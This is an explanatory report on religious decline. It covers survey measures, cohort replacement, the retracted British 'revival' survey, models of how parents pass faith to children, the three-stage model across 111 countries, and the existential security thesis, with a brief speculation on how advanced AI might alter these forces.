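# Secularization: why dominant beliefs lose their hold, and what advanced AI would change

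## What religious decline is and how it is measured

Secularization is the decline of religion in a society. In most rich countries, religious belief and practice were once nearly universal but have shrunk over several generations. In a few of these countries, most people now have no religion. *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center study, found that this was true of 54% of the Dutch and 51% of New Zealanders in 2020. Karl Marx, Émile Durkheim and Max Weber expected something like this wherever societies modernised. The sociologist Peter Berger did too, but in 1999 he argued that the Islamic revival since the 1970s and the growth of evangelical Christianity proved the theory had failed. By 2015 he conceded that it was not entirely wrong.

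Part of the disagreement about secularization comes from the word itself, which sociologists use for three different changes. Institutions can leave church control, as when Henry VIII seized England's monasteries or when Harvard became a secular university. Religion can become private, so that people still pray but stop bringing their faith into politics or work. And people can become less religious. A country can have one of these changes without the others. In 1791 the United States barred Congress from setting up a national church, and church membership then grew for much of the next two centuries. Denmark still has a state church, but few Danes attend it. In this report, secularization means people becoming less religious, and the other two changes are discussed only as possible causes.

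### Four measures

Nobody can observe religiousness directly, so researchers ask about four things.

Practice is what people do, mostly attending services and praying. Personal importance is how much people say religion matters to them. Gallup, the American polling firm, asks whether it is very, fairly or not very important in their own life. Belief is what people hold to be true, for instance that God exists, and how sure they are of it. Affiliation is whether they count themselves as members of a religion. The British Social Attitudes survey measures this with the question "Do you regard yourself as belonging to any particular religion?"

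The four measures can give very different results in the same country. In Denmark, 79% of adults over 40 have a religion, yet attendance is low at every age and few people of any age call religion important, according to Pew Research Center's *How religion declines around the world*. In Senegal, almost every adult is a Muslim and calls religion very important, but weekly attendance is 78% among older adults and 14 points lower among those under 40. Someone who looked only at affiliation would rank older Danes as fairly religious and see no change in Senegal. The two countries look so different because practice usually falls first and affiliation last. Belief can also outlast affiliation. Pew found in 2024 that 69% of Americans without a religion believed in God or some higher power.

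Survey method also affects the results. Pew conducted its large American studies of 2007 and 2014 by telephone, but it ran the 2023–24 study mostly online and on paper, so Pew does not compare the new attendance figures with the earlier ones. Many long-running surveys have the same problem, which makes changes of two or three percentage points hard to trust.

### The world from 2010 to 2020

Religious affiliation is a crude measure, but worldwide counts depend on it because censuses record it. Hackett and colleagues combined more than 2,700 censuses and surveys from 201 countries and territories. In 35 of these places, the share of people with any religion fell by at least 5 percentage points in ten years. The drop was 17 points in Australia and Chile, 16 in Uruguay and 13 in the United States. The unaffiliated share did not shrink by as much as 5 points in any country.

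Most of this change came from people leaving religion. In 117 countries with suitable surveys, Hackett and colleagues compared the religion adults aged 18 to 54 grew up in with the one they have now. For every adult who had joined a religion after growing up without one, 3.2 had grown up in a religion and no longer had one.

The share of people worldwide who had a religion barely changed, from 76.7% in 2010 to 75.8% in 2020. This differs from the national figures because each country counts toward the global share in proportion to its population. Suppose two countries have 100 million people each. In the first, the religious share falls from 60% to 50% while the population stays level. In the second, it falls from 95% to 94% while the population doubles. Both countries have become less religious, but their combined religious share has risen from 77.5% to 79.3% because a larger proportion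 of their people now live in the more religious country.

The world may become more religious even as many of its countries become less so, if the more religious countries grow faster. Sub-Saharan Africa, where under 3% of people have no religion, increased its share of world population by 2 points between 2010 and 2020, to 14.3%. China, where 90% have none, is home to about two thirds of the world's unaffiliated people, and its share of world population has shrunk. In 2015 Pew projected that the unaffiliated would fall from 16.4% of the world's population in 2010 to 13.2% in 2050, mainly because religious populations are younger and have more children. The projection left out any effect of future economic development on belief, and over its first ten years the unaffiliated share rose instead. Up to 2020, people leaving religion had slightly more than offset the higher birth rates of religious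 populations.

Global totals like these can depend heavily on how people are classified. Pew has since raised its estimate of the religiously unaffiliated share of the world's population in 2010 from 16.4% to 23.3%, largely by reclassifying people in China. That revision is about seven times as large as the change Pew measured from 2010 to 2020.

### Age, period and cohort

In almost every survey in a secularizing country, the young are less religious than the old. There are three possible reasons, with very different consequences. An age effect is a change that comes with getting older. For example, people might return to church when they have children or face death. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times, usually traced to how they grew up. A period effect is an event or mood that influences people of all ages at once.

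Suppose a country has three equally large adult age groups, and in a 2000 survey 40% of the youngest group, 60% of the middle group and 80% of the oldest are religious. The results of a second survey in 2020 would depend on what causes the gap between the groups.

| Age group | 2000 | 2020, if the gap comes from age | 2020, if the gap comes from cohort | 2020, if the gap comes from age and an event costs everyone 10 points |
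|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 40–59 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 60–79 | 80% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| All adults | 60% | 60% | 40% | 50% |

A pure age effect leaves the average unchanged, because each generation becomes more devout as it ages. Under a pure cohort effect, the average falls by 20 points without anyone changing their mind, because the most religious group has died and a less religious one has grown up. Demographers call this cohort replacement. It is slow, steady and hard for the people living through it to notice.

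The cohort column has a second possible explanation. If people gain 20 points with each step in age, but something also lowered everyone's figure by 20 points between the surveys, the result is again 20, 40 and 60. No statistical method can distinguish the two explanations from these figures alone, because a person's year of birth is just the survey year minus their age. Researchers have to add an assumption or outside evidence, and they usually ask whether people really do return to religion as they age.

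American data give little support to the idea that people become more religious as they age. *Religion Holds Steady in America* (Smith 2025), a Pew report, attributes the long decline largely to cohort replacement, but adds that every birth cohort, including the oldest, also became less religious as it aged. Aging could still make people more religious if a larger general decline outweighed its effect. Comparing people of the same age in different years removes the effect of age and shows a clear drop: 74% of Americans aged 18 to 24 had a religion in 2007, 63% in 2014 and 56% in 2023–24.

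### The American plateau

Then the decline seemed to stop. The Christian share of American adults fell from 78% in 2007 to 71% in 2014 and 62% in 2023–24, as The Week's *US Christianity's long decline has halted, Pew finds* reported, but nearly all of the drop after 2014 came before about 2019. In each of Pew's yearly surveys since 2020, about 70% of adults have identified with a religion. Prayer, attendance at services and the importance people give religion have also held fairly steady. In 2025, 46% of adults prayed daily and 34% went to services at least monthly, according to Pew figures in the National Catholic Reporter. The share telling Gallup that religion is "very important" has stayed between 46% and 48% since 2022.

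PRRI (2026), a polling institute that specialises in religion, surveyed 40,000 randomly sampled Americans and found a similar result for affiliation. The unaffiliated rose from 21% in 2013 to 28% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. But 53% of adults now seldom or never attend religious services, up from 42% in 2013.

The plateau may not last, because young adults are still much less likely than old ones to have a religion. Smith followed birth cohorts between 2020 and 2025 and found hardly any change within them. The share with a religion went from 84% to 83% among the oldest adults and from 57% to 55% among those born between 1995 and 2002. The decline within each generation has therefore paused, but the 28-point gap between these two groups remains, and it lowers the average as older people die and younger ones replace them. If about 7% of adults leave the population over five years and as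 many young ones enter it, the average drops by some 2 points, which is easy to miss in the normal variation between surveys. Over thirty years the fall would be large, unless the newest adults turn out more religious than the ones just before them.

### Reports of a revival among the young

Between 2024 and 2026 many news stories claimed that religion was reviving. The best-known were about *The Quiet Revival*, a report published in April 2025 by the Bible Society, a Christian charity. Based on surveys by the polling firm YouGov, it said that the share of people aged 18 to 34 in England and Wales who regularly went to church had more than tripled between 2018 and 2024.

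YouGov's respondents came from an opt-in panel, whose members sign up to answer surveys, often for small payments. For a probability sample, researchers instead draw people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all postal addresses. Probability samples in Britain suggested decline rather than revival. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* compared the claim of a revival with the Labour Force Survey, which interviews more than 50,000 people a quarter. The share of 18- to 34-year-olds in that survey who called themselves Christian fell from 37% in early 2018 to 28% in summer 2025.

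Bad answers in opt-in panels can look like a religious revival. Some members click at random or say yes to everything to finish quickly, and young members seem to do it most. In one Pew test, 12% of young opt-in respondents claimed to have a licence to pilot a nuclear submarine. If 5% of young people attend church, and one respondent in ten is a fake who answers yes, the survey will report 14.5%. The political scientist Sean Westwood has shown that language models can now fill in such surveys while evading the usual fraud checks, so the problem is likely to get worse.

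The Bible Society withdrew its report on 26 March 2026 after YouGov admitted that it had never switched on some of its quality controls, according to the society's chief executive in Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026). David Voas, a sociologist who had doubted the result from the start, also blamed the society for ignoring expert warnings. The society maintains that its main message is true and has ordered new surveys, including probability samples, which it hoped to report in autumn 2026, according to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report*.

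*No revival in sight*, a report by NatCen, the research institute that runs the British Social Attitudes survey, gives the survey's 2025 figures, which come from a random sample. In 2025, 5% of British adults attended a Christian service weekly, down from 8% in 2018. Among those under 35 the figure was 4%, about where it has been since 2017. Attendance among people aged 70 and over halved in the same years, from 18% to 9%, so a congregation may well look younger without having gained any young members.

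The Bible Society also argues that young people who call themselves Christian practise more than older ones do. NatCen found some support for this, but the difference is about six points, and it was seven before the pandemic. Young Christians have also become a small group. A quarter of young adults identify as Christian, compared with 52% of people over 55. When casual members stop calling themselves Christian, those who remain will look more devout on average even if nobody has become more devout.

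The American evidence for a revival is better but narrow. In April 2026 Gallup reported that 42% of men aged 18 to 29 called religion "very important", up from 28% a few years earlier. Axios' *Religious resurgence stirs Gen Z* (2026) set this rise beside weaker signs from other surveys. Gallup interviews people by telephone rather than using an opt-in panel. But Hagstrom, a reporter at Fox News Digital, noted that the figure came from only 295 young men, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way before adjusting for weighting. A 14-point rise is probably too big to be chance alone, though it comes from one striking subgroup among the many a pollster could have picked.

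Other measures don't show the rise that Gallup found among young men. In PRRI's much larger sample, 35% of young men had no religion in both 2013 and 2025, and their weekly attendance was flat. If Gallup's rise is real, then religion has come to matter more to young men who mostly had one already. PRRI found that the unaffiliated share of young women rose from 29% in 2013 to 43% in 2025. Women in this age group are no longer more religious than men, and Pew and PRRI both attribute that to women leaving religion.

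Higher attendance among the youngest adults may also be temporary. In Pew's 2023–24 study, 30% of the very youngest adults went to services at least monthly, against 24% of those slightly older. Pew found the same pattern in 2014, and in 2007 the youngest were level with the group just above them, but both times the youngest later fell behind. More than half of Americans aged 18 to 24 live with their parents, and many probably keep the family's religious habits until they move out. Frank Newport, a senior scientist at Gallup, however, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the decline among young people is beginning to stop. The evidence so far makes it plausible that the decline is halting, but not that it is reversing.

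### Why belief declines

Scholars have three main explanations for the long decline. The existential security explanation is that people who can take their survival for granted feel less need for the reassurance religion offers. In his early work, Berger attributed the decline to pluralism, since a faith stops seeming self-evident once its members live among people who believe something else. Religious market theory holds that demand for religion hardly changes and that participation depends on how hard churches have to compete for members. Much of this theory's appeal comes from the United States, which stayed devout for a long time while it grew rich.

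These explanations matter beyond religion. Christianity was once the dominant value system in northern Europe. Almost everyone professed it, and schools, courts and rulers took it for granted. Its decline is among the best documented of its kind. Any future value system that becomes as dominant, religious or not, will face the same forces unless something alters them. Advanced AI, meaning AI able to do nearly all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as people, might alter all of them. It could make life far safer or far less safe, expose people to rival beliefs or shield them from those beliefs, and help those in power teach or enforce a creed. It is unclear which of the forces that wore down religious belief it would strengthen and which it would weaken.

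## How belief fades from one generation to the next

Scholars have proposed rising security, contact with rival beliefs and competition between churches as explanations of why religion declines. They disagree much less about how it declines, at least in Europe. Few adults give up a settled faith, but each generation ends up less religious than its parents.

### When people leave

People who go to church in their twenties will probably go for the rest of their lives, according to Voas's Church Times article *A lost generation* (2018). Some adults become more devout and others drift away, but in Britain the two groups roughly cancel out. In *Hard evidence*, an article for The Conversation, Voas explains that most of the adults missing from British churches never started going, rather than having stopped.

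Still, many Britons have left a religion. Half of those who now have none grew up in a religious household, according to *Non-religion is the new normal* (2026), an analysis of the British Social Attitudes survey by the campaigning charity Humanists UK. Most of them probably left young. *Religious involvement over the life course* finds that people in Western countries drift away from religion as they become adults. Before then, parents largely decide whether the family goes to church, and afterwards people's habits rarely change much.

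In *The Rise and Fall of Fuzzy Fidelity in Europe* (2009), Voas found that each generation was less religious than the one before in all 21 European countries he studied. He used a survey from 2002–03 and combined each person's answers about affiliation, attendance, prayer and the importance of religion into one score. Older people might also score higher if people started out secular and grew devout with age. But if people turned to religion when they married, had children or neared death, scores would jump at those ages, and they changed smoothly from one year of birth to the next. Young Italians scored closer to older Swedes than to their own grandparents. In Israel, which the survey also covered, older people were no more religious than the young, so Voas's score does not produce an age gap by itself.

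The United States is a partial exception. As Smith found, every American generation has also become less religious as it aged.

### Belief without practice

The leading account of why religious parents have less religious children is that the parents keep their belief but practice it less. They go to church less, pray less at home or stop fasting. They may still tell their children that God exists, but the children see few acts that would make sense only if their parents meant it, so they believe less. When they become parents themselves, their own children see even fewer such acts.

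The evolutionary anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls such acts credibility-enhancing displays. They involve a sacrifice that shows a person believes what they say, which makes others more likely to believe it. A learner who believed everything would be easy to fool, so it makes sense to give more weight to people who have sacrificed something for their opinion. Lanman (2012), in *The Importance of Religious Displays for Belief Acquisition and Secularization*, gathers evidence for this from outside religion. Children will not eat food from a stranger until the stranger eats some. They believe in germs, which they see adults wash off their hands, more readily than in the Tooth Fairy. In one experiment, convicted criminals who argued for stronger courts were more persuasive than criminals who argued for weaker ones, and also more persuasive than prosecutors. Displays should matter even more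 in religion, because a child has no way to check whether God exists.

Lanman also ran an online survey that asked people how often their parents had gone to services, whether they had fasted or made other sacrifices, and how much emotion they had shown. Believers averaged 20.2 and non-believers 10.4. Among people whose parents had believed in a god or some other supernatural being, the averages were 21.0 and 11.8. The second comparison matters more because the parents in both groups believed but differed in how much they acted on it. One 21-year-old atheist said that her mother called herself a Christian but never seemed to pray or go to services: "It's hard for me to believe that she actually believes it."

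The survey is weak evidence on its own. Lanman recruited largely through atheist groups and online forums, and his published statistics imply that only about 30 of the 674 people he compared were believers. Respondents also described their childhoods from memory, and an atheist may remember the same parents as less devout than a believing sibling does.

In a study that Lanman cites, Roger Dudley avoided the problem with memory by surveying American teenagers in the Seventh-day Adventist Church before any of them had left, then surveying the same people again as adults. Apart from whether the teenagers said they planned to leave, the best predictors of who stayed were how often their mother and father went to church and how often the family worshipped together.

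In *Religious actions speak louder than words*, Lanman and Buhrmester (2017) described their study of 316 American adults as an initial test of the idea that children are more likely to believe when their caregivers act on their faith. Participants whose caregivers had done so were more likely to believe in God, as Knox reported in *When training children, walk the walk*. Lanman told PsyPost that the claim is about probabilities, since some children see a great deal of religious commitment and reject it, while others see hardly any and believe.

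The Czech Republic and Slovakia were one country for most of the twentieth century and have similar institutions, but Slovaks are far more religious. To find out why, Willard and Cingl (2017), in *Testing theories of secularization and religious belief*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,022 people in the two countries. According to Patheos' *Cognitive biases don’t explain religion, after all*, education had no effect on belief in God or on religious practice. People in insecure circumstances, such as areas of high unemployment, practised slightly more, but the effect was much too small to explain the gap between the countries. Willard and Cingl also predicted that people who had not seen adults act religiously when they were children would be less religious. Other researchers now cite the study as evidence that belief fails to pass on when displays of it become rare.

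None of these studies can show that displays cause belief. Parents who fast and go to church every week also tend to have religious friends, choose religious schools and talk about God more, and any of these could persuade the child instead. An experiment to separate these influences would be hard to run because researchers can't randomly assign children to devout parents.

The account does explain some otherwise puzzling facts about Britain. In a European survey that Voas used, only 36% of Britons who called religion very important named faith among the qualities that children should especially learn at home, as did 10% of those who called it "quite important". British Muslims are much better at keeping their children in the faith, and they make far more visible sacrifices. Most go without food and drink in daylight for a month each year, and most never drink alcohol.

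### Halving in each generation

Voas and Crockett (2005) estimated in *Religion in Britain* that British parents transmitted only about half of their religiosity to their children, while nonreligious parents almost always passed on their lack of religion. According to a blog post about the paper by a pastor writing as bromleyboy (2005, *Sociologists and faith*), children with two churchgoing parents had about a 48% chance of becoming churchgoers, and children with one had half that chance.

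These rates are enough to work out what happens to a whole population. Call the religious share of adults *r*, and assume for the moment that people choose partners without regard to religion, that religious and non-religious couples have the same number of children, and that nobody converts as an adult. Then both partners are religious in *r*² of couples and exactly one is in 2*r*(1 − *r*). If two religious parents pass on their faith half the time and one parent does so a quarter of the time, the religious share of the children is

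*r*′ = ½ × *r*² + ¼ × 2*r*(1 − *r*) = *r*/2.

The share of people who hold a faith halves in each generation, whatever it was at the start. If 80% of one generation holds it, 40% of the next will, then 20% and then 10%.

Devout people often look for devout partners, so couples do not form at random. The table shows three ways of pairing people in a starting population that is 60% religious. The last three columns give the religious share of the children, depending on how likely a couple with one religious parent is to pass on religion. Two religious parents pass it on half the time in every case.

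| How people pair | Both religious | One religious | Neither | Children, if one parent succeeds 25% of the time | If 15% | If 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious marry only each other | 60% | 0% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| At random | 36% | 48% | 16% | 30% | 25% | 35% |
| As many mixed couples as possible | 20% | 80% | 0% | 30% | 22% | 38% |

At the British rates, the share of children who grow up religious doesn't depend on whether religious people marry each other. One religious parent is half as effective as two at passing on religion, so each religious adult contributes the same amount whomever they marry. Marrying within the faith helps only when one religious parent is less than half as effective as two. Even then, the share of children who are religious can't exceed half the share of parents who are, because two religious parents still pass on their religion to only half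 their children.

The religious share of the population also halves each generation only if few children of non-religious parents become religious. If half of them did, the share would settle at 50% instead of shrinking towards zero. In the Humanists UK analysis, 94% of young adults who grew up without a religion still have none. If that means about 6% of children with two non-religious parents become religious, and people choose partners regardless of religion, the share would stop falling at about 9%.

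British figures roughly follow the halving rule. Voas reports that nearly three quarters of people aged 75 and over identified as Christian in 2015–16. Two halvings would leave about 19% in their grandchildren's generation, but about 25% of people aged 18 to 24 identified as Christian. Anglican identification fell faster than the rule predicts. In England, 43% of the oldest group called themselves Anglican, and two halvings would leave 11%, but under 5% of adults below 35 did so.

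The rule also can't have held for the whole decline. *The Sociology of Late Secularization* describes British churchgoing as having come very close to halving in each generation since 1851. A generation is about thirty years, so halving from 1851 to 2025 would leave less than 2% of people in church even if everyone had gone at the start. But NatCen found 5% attending a Christian service weekly in 2025. Either the decline was slower in its early stages, or later arrivals such as churchgoing immigrants have made up some of the loss.

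If 40% of a country is religious and that share halves every thirty years, it falls by slightly under one percentage point in the first year. Longer lives would slow the decline further, because the older, more religious generations would stay in the population for longer.

### Lukewarm believers

Describing the decline as a halving assumes that people are either religious or not, but about half of Europeans in 2002–03 were somewhere in between. Voas counted people as religious if they rated their religiosity at least 6 out of 10 and either attended services monthly or rated the importance of religion at least 6 out of 10. He counted them as secular if they hardly ever prayed or attended and gave both religiosity and importance 2 or less. Everyone else had what he calls fuzzy fidelity, a casual loyalty to tradition. They might marry in church, believe in "something out there" and tick "Christian"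 on a form, but in most countries few of them thought religion mattered much in their lives.

Some scholars hope that this middle group is a new and lasting kind of religiosity. The sociologist Grace Davie described Britain in the 1990s as "believing without belonging". Voas thinks the group is a stage on the way out of religion. His model makes one assumption, that people stop being religious before they become wholly secular. It starts with a population that is 95% religious, 1% secular and 4% in between, and runs for 200 years. At first the religious share shrinks a little faster than the secular share grows, so the middle group grows. Not long after the secular outnumber the religious, the middle group begins to shrink too.

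European countries appear to be at different points on this curve. In Greece and Italy, the lukewarm share grew from older generations to younger ones, while in Sweden and the Czech Republic it was already falling slightly. Voas placed each country where it fitted best, which makes a good fit easier to get. Even so, France and Denmark fit badly. In France, the religious share had fallen little in recent decades, and the secular share had grown at the expense of the lukewarm. Denmark had fewer secular people than the model implies. Wildman's *Modeling Fuzzy Fidelity* describes a later, broader test that compared a simulation built on the model with nine rounds of the same European survey. The best explanation for the changes was that parents passed on religion to their children less strongly, to a degree that depended on how religious their surroundings were.

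The account of displays is about lukewarm parents, who believe something but rarely do anything that would convince a child. If that account is right, belief should decline soon after practice does. Voas and Crockett found that religious belief in Britain had fallen as fast as attendance and affiliation.

The evidence from Sweden is less clear. Hagevi (2017), in *Religious Change over the Generations in an Extremely Secular Society*, found that generations born after 1970 took more interest in ideas such as salvation, although church attendance kept falling. He attributes this to the Church of Sweden losing influence over everyday life. But he measured interest, which he defines as attention that need not change behaviour, and people who never act on an interest may struggle to pass it on.

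### Three stages in 111 countries

Until recently, nearly all the evidence for a common path came from Western countries with a Christian past. *The three stages of religious decline around the world* (Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues, Nature Communications, August 2025) extended the test to 111 countries. It used Pew surveys from 2008 to 2023 to compare adults under 40 with older adults on whether they went to services weekly, called religion very important and had a religion.

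They propose that religion declines in a fixed order, with practice falling first, then the importance people give religion, then affiliation. People drop the most demanding parts first, and calling yourself a Muslim or a Lutheran takes no effort. This order also fits the account of displays, because the first thing a generation gives up is the practice its children would have seen.

Senegal, where the young are behind their elders only in attendance, is near the start of this path. Denmark is near the end, and the remaining gap is in affiliation, where the young are 26 points behind. Countries in the middle, including the United States, have gaps on all three measures. In very religious countries such as Ethiopia, Nigeria, Niger and Mali, the young are about as religious as the old, and Stolz and colleagues conclude that the transition has not begun there.

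To test the order formally, they gave each country a secularity score based on all three measures. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, for each measure:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(*a*(*s* − *b*))).

Here *s* is the country's secularity score, *a* sets how steeply the share falls, and *b* is the midpoint, the score at which the share reaches one half. The share falls slowly at first, fastest around the midpoint and slowly again at the end. Old and young get separate curves, and the full model also adjusts for things such as migration and government policy on religion. These were the midpoints:

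| Measure | Adults 40 and over | Adults under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly attendance | −0.37 | −0.53 |
| Religion very important | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| Has a religion | 1.01 | 0.81 |

A lower midpoint means the share reaches one half in a less secular country. Attendance reaches that point first, importance soon after and affiliation much later. The young are ahead of the old on all three measures. A second set of surveys, covering 58 countries, gave nearly the same result.

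This order is partly a result of the measures chosen. In the average country, 40% attend weekly, 54% call religion very important and 88% have a religion, so attendance would reach the halfway mark well before affiliation almost regardless of history. Stolz and colleagues report that other cut-off points gave similar results. The age gaps are stronger evidence, because they move from attendance to importance to affiliation as countries become more secular. The choice of measures does not explain why the young differ from the old on attendance in Senegal and on affiliation in Denmark.

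To turn a ranking of countries into a history, Stolz and colleagues assume that Senegal today is where Denmark once was. To check this, they took 17 countries with at least five surveys each between 1981 and 2022. They placed each country on the S-curve according to how religious it was, then calculated how many years the curve had to span to match the slopes observed within countries. The result was close to 250 years, somewhat longer than the 200 years in Voas's model.

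This estimate deserves little confidence. It rests on at most 40 years of data for any country, about a sixth of the supposed 250-year decline, and assumes that all countries move at the same constant speed. South Africa became more religious on all three measures over the period. The curve fitted worst for affiliation, the last stage. If a country can grow more religious for decades, a 250-year curve is a poor guide to when its decline will end. Stolz and colleagues call the short time span their most important limitation and add that the assumption of a shared path could prove wrong.

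Several countries don't fit the order. In Israel the young are about as religious as the old. In eastern post-communist countries such as Russia and Georgia, where a nationalist revival followed communist suppression of religion, age gaps are small or reversed. Pew Research Center leaves Israel and 16 of these countries, about 15% of the countries surveyed, out of its chart of the pattern. Stolz and colleagues proposed their explanation for the eastern countries after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested separately. The model also underestimates how secular the young are in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. No mainly Muslim country has yet reached the third stage, and there is no way to know whether any will.

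The model still describes Europe's past well. Religious attendance began to drop in the nineteenth century, the importance people gave religion followed, and affiliation started falling in the 1960s. In an interview for LIVES's *The great religious decline* (2025), Stolz said that the process is predictable under stable conditions, but that a world war or the destruction of the welfare state could change everything.

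### Large religious families

Higher birth rates among religious people counteract these losses. A religion that loses half its children could still hold its share of the population if its members had enough children. The number needed depends on the share of children who stay and on how large the religion already is. The table shows how many children religious couples must have, as a multiple of what other couples have, to keep their share of the population the same. It assumes that religious people marry only each other and that nobody converts or immigrates.

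| Children who stay religious | If 5% of people are religious | If 20% are | If 40% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 times | 2.7 times | 6 times |
| 70% | 1.5 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

At the British rate of transmission, where half the children of religious parents leave the religion, extra births can't stop a large religion from shrinking. A faith held by 40% of people whose couples have 30% more children than others would fall to 23% in the next generation, against 20% without the extra births. Once a religion covers half the population or more, no birth rate is high enough to maintain its share, because only half of children would keep the faith even if every child in the country were born to religious parents.

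A strict religious minority can grow quickly if it has many children and keeps most of them in the faith. If 2% of people belong to a group that has twice as many children as everyone else and keeps 90% of them, the group grows to 26% of the population in five generations, or about 150 years. This assumes that its birth rate and retention stay that high throughout, even though the people around it have smaller families and less hold on their young. Growth like this has already changed Israel, where religiously conservative Jews have more children than secular ones. So many younger Israelis come from Orthodox and ultra-Orthodox families that Israel lacks the age gap found in most other countries, where younger people are less religious than older ones.

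Over several generations, this process would also change who the remaining believers are, as the children of lukewarm families became secular and a growing share of believers came from groups that are good at keeping their children in the faith. The average rate of transmission would then rise, and the decline would slow or stop well above the floor that conversion alone would set. Europe also gains believers through immigration from more religious countries, as Engelsberg Ideas' *The Future of Europe* points out. How long this renewal lasts depends on whether the immigrants' children and grandchildren keep the faith as well as British Muslims have so far.

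Differences in birth rates between countries do more to sustain religion than differences within most countries, and from 2010 to 2020 births nearly made up for the people leaving religion worldwide. But Voas modelled the secular transition on the demographic transition, the shift from high to low birth and death rates as countries develop. If development drives both, birth rates in the most religious countries will fall at about the same time as children there start leaving religion.

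## Rising security and the need for reassurance

If belief fades because parents practise less, something must have made the first of those parents practise less. In *Sacred and Secular* (2004), the political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argued that it was safety, since religion thrives where people fear for their survival and declines where they don't.

### Why danger would make people religious

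Zhirkov and Inglehart (2019), in *Human Security and Religious Change*, conclude that religion declines only where people feel safe, however much science they know. Older theories of modernization held that science would make religion unnecessary by explaining the world better, but religion persisted as scientific knowledge spread worldwide in the twentieth century.

Hunger, disease, war, crime and natural disasters weaken this feeling of existential security. Norris and Inglehart suspect that dangers to a whole society, such as famine or invasion, matter more than dangers to one person or household, such as serious illness or the loss of a job. Even a well-fed family, for example, worries if its neighbours' children often die.

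Danger leads people to religion for psychological reasons. People under extreme stress tend to withdraw and give up. Most major religions teach that a higher power will make things turn out well, and someone who believes this can set the worry aside and deal with the immediate problem. Molteni's *Rising Security and Religious Decline* (2024) reviews the research on the theory and points to an early version from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski. He noticed that people used magic to calm their fears about risky work such as fishing, and that the magic mattered less once they could reliably control the work.

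Average income can be a poor guide to how safe people feel, because an oil exporter may have a high national income while many of its people are poor. In their 2012 chapter *Comparing Secularization Worldwide*, Norris and Inglehart therefore include economic equality among the causes of religious decline, along with each society's religious traditions.

They also think that childhood conditions matter most. Someone who went hungry as a child may stay devout through a comfortable old age, so a country that becomes safe will become secular only as generations raised in safety replace older ones.

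The delay can be very long. Suppose a country becomes safe in 1950 and stays equally safe. Half of the people born before 1950 attend services all their lives, but only 20% of those born later do. If adults are spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 78, attendance will still be 50% in 1968, because no adult has grown up in safety yet. It will then fall by half a point a year until it reaches 20% in 2028. Safety caused the whole decline, even though it did not change during the sixty years in which attendance fell.

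### Comparing safe and unsafe countries

Nobody seriously disputes that countries where people live longer, earn more and lose fewer infants are less religious on average. But this pattern doesn't show that the people who feel unsafe are the ones who turn to religion. In *Reexamining Evidence for the Security Thesis*, Norris and Inglehart (2012) accepted that the first edition of their book had not shown this link among individuals.

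*Are High Levels of Existential Security Conducive to Secularization?* uses a 2007 Gallup poll of 132 countries to build an index of poverty as people experience it. The index covers whether people had gone without food or shelter, whether their homes had running water and electricity, and whether they had health problems. About nine in ten people who lacked the most basic necessities said religion was important in their daily lives, compared with about six in ten of those who had them. The pattern also held within the United States.

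Norris and Inglehart use inequality to explain why the United States stayed religious while it grew rich. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has it all. In the mid-2000s it was 0.38 in the United States after taxes and benefits, compared with 0.23 in Sweden and Denmark. An American who falls ill or loses a job risks a larger drop in living standards than a Swede. But inequality can't easily explain the decline of American religion since the 1990s, because American incomes did not become more equal in those years.

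Zhirkov and Inglehart tried to show that security also affects whether countries become more or less religious. They combined 294 national surveys conducted in 65 societies between 1981 and 2014 and scored each society's religiosity from 0 to 100, based on attendance, the importance of religion, the importance of God and whether people called themselves religious. They measured security by infant mortality in the early 1990s, which ranged from about 4 deaths per 1,000 births in the safest societies to about 126 in the least safe.

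At the start of the period, the safest societies scored about 29 points lower than the least safe ones with the same religious tradition and political history, and by the end they scored about 39 points lower. For a Catholic country that had never been communist, the model's estimated fall over the 33 years is about 12 points at the highest level of security. At the lowest level it is 1 or 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

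National income did not predict the trend reliably. Zhirkov and Inglehart think this is because infant mortality also reflects health care, disease and war. This explanation fits their theory, but they offered it after seeing the results.

Zhirkov and Inglehart also report that insecure societies became more religious. Their estimates suggest that insecurity alone could stop the decline but not produce much growth. The largest gains were in countries with an Orthodox Christian tradition, where they were about 24 points larger than in comparable Catholic countries, whatever the level of security. Zhirkov and Inglehart suggest that religion had become part of national identity there.

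### A faster decline since 2007

People in 33 of 49 countries became more religious between 1981 and 2007, according to a note Inglehart wrote for the World Values Survey, the international project that supplies much of his data. But between about 2007 and 2019, people in 43 of the 49 became less religious.

Security rises slowly, so it can't easily explain a sudden reversal. *Religion's Sudden Decline* (Inglehart, 2020) adds a second route from security to secularization, through norms about childbearing and sex. For centuries the major religions encouraged women to have as many children as possible and condemned sexual behaviour that could not lead to births. Societies where many children died needed such norms. If half of all children die before adulthood, women must have four each to keep the population level, but if nearly all survive, two are almost enough.

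The norms also require people to suppress strong desires, and Inglehart argues that younger generations abandon these norms once survival seems certain. Because religions had presented the norms as absolute moral rules, people who come to accept divorce, contraception or homosexuality end up in conflict with their church, and many lose their attachment to it.

The change can speed up because people care what others think. While most of a society supports the old norms, those who disagree tend to keep quiet, which slows the change. Once most people support the new norms, the same wish for approval pushes others towards them. Inglehart calls this a tipping point in *Secularization Accelerates in High-Income Countries*, a chapter of the book. In an article for his publisher, Oxford University Press (2020), he wrote that almost all high-income societies had recently reached it. He also blamed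 part of religion's decline in America on the Republican Party's courting of conservative Christians since the 1990s.

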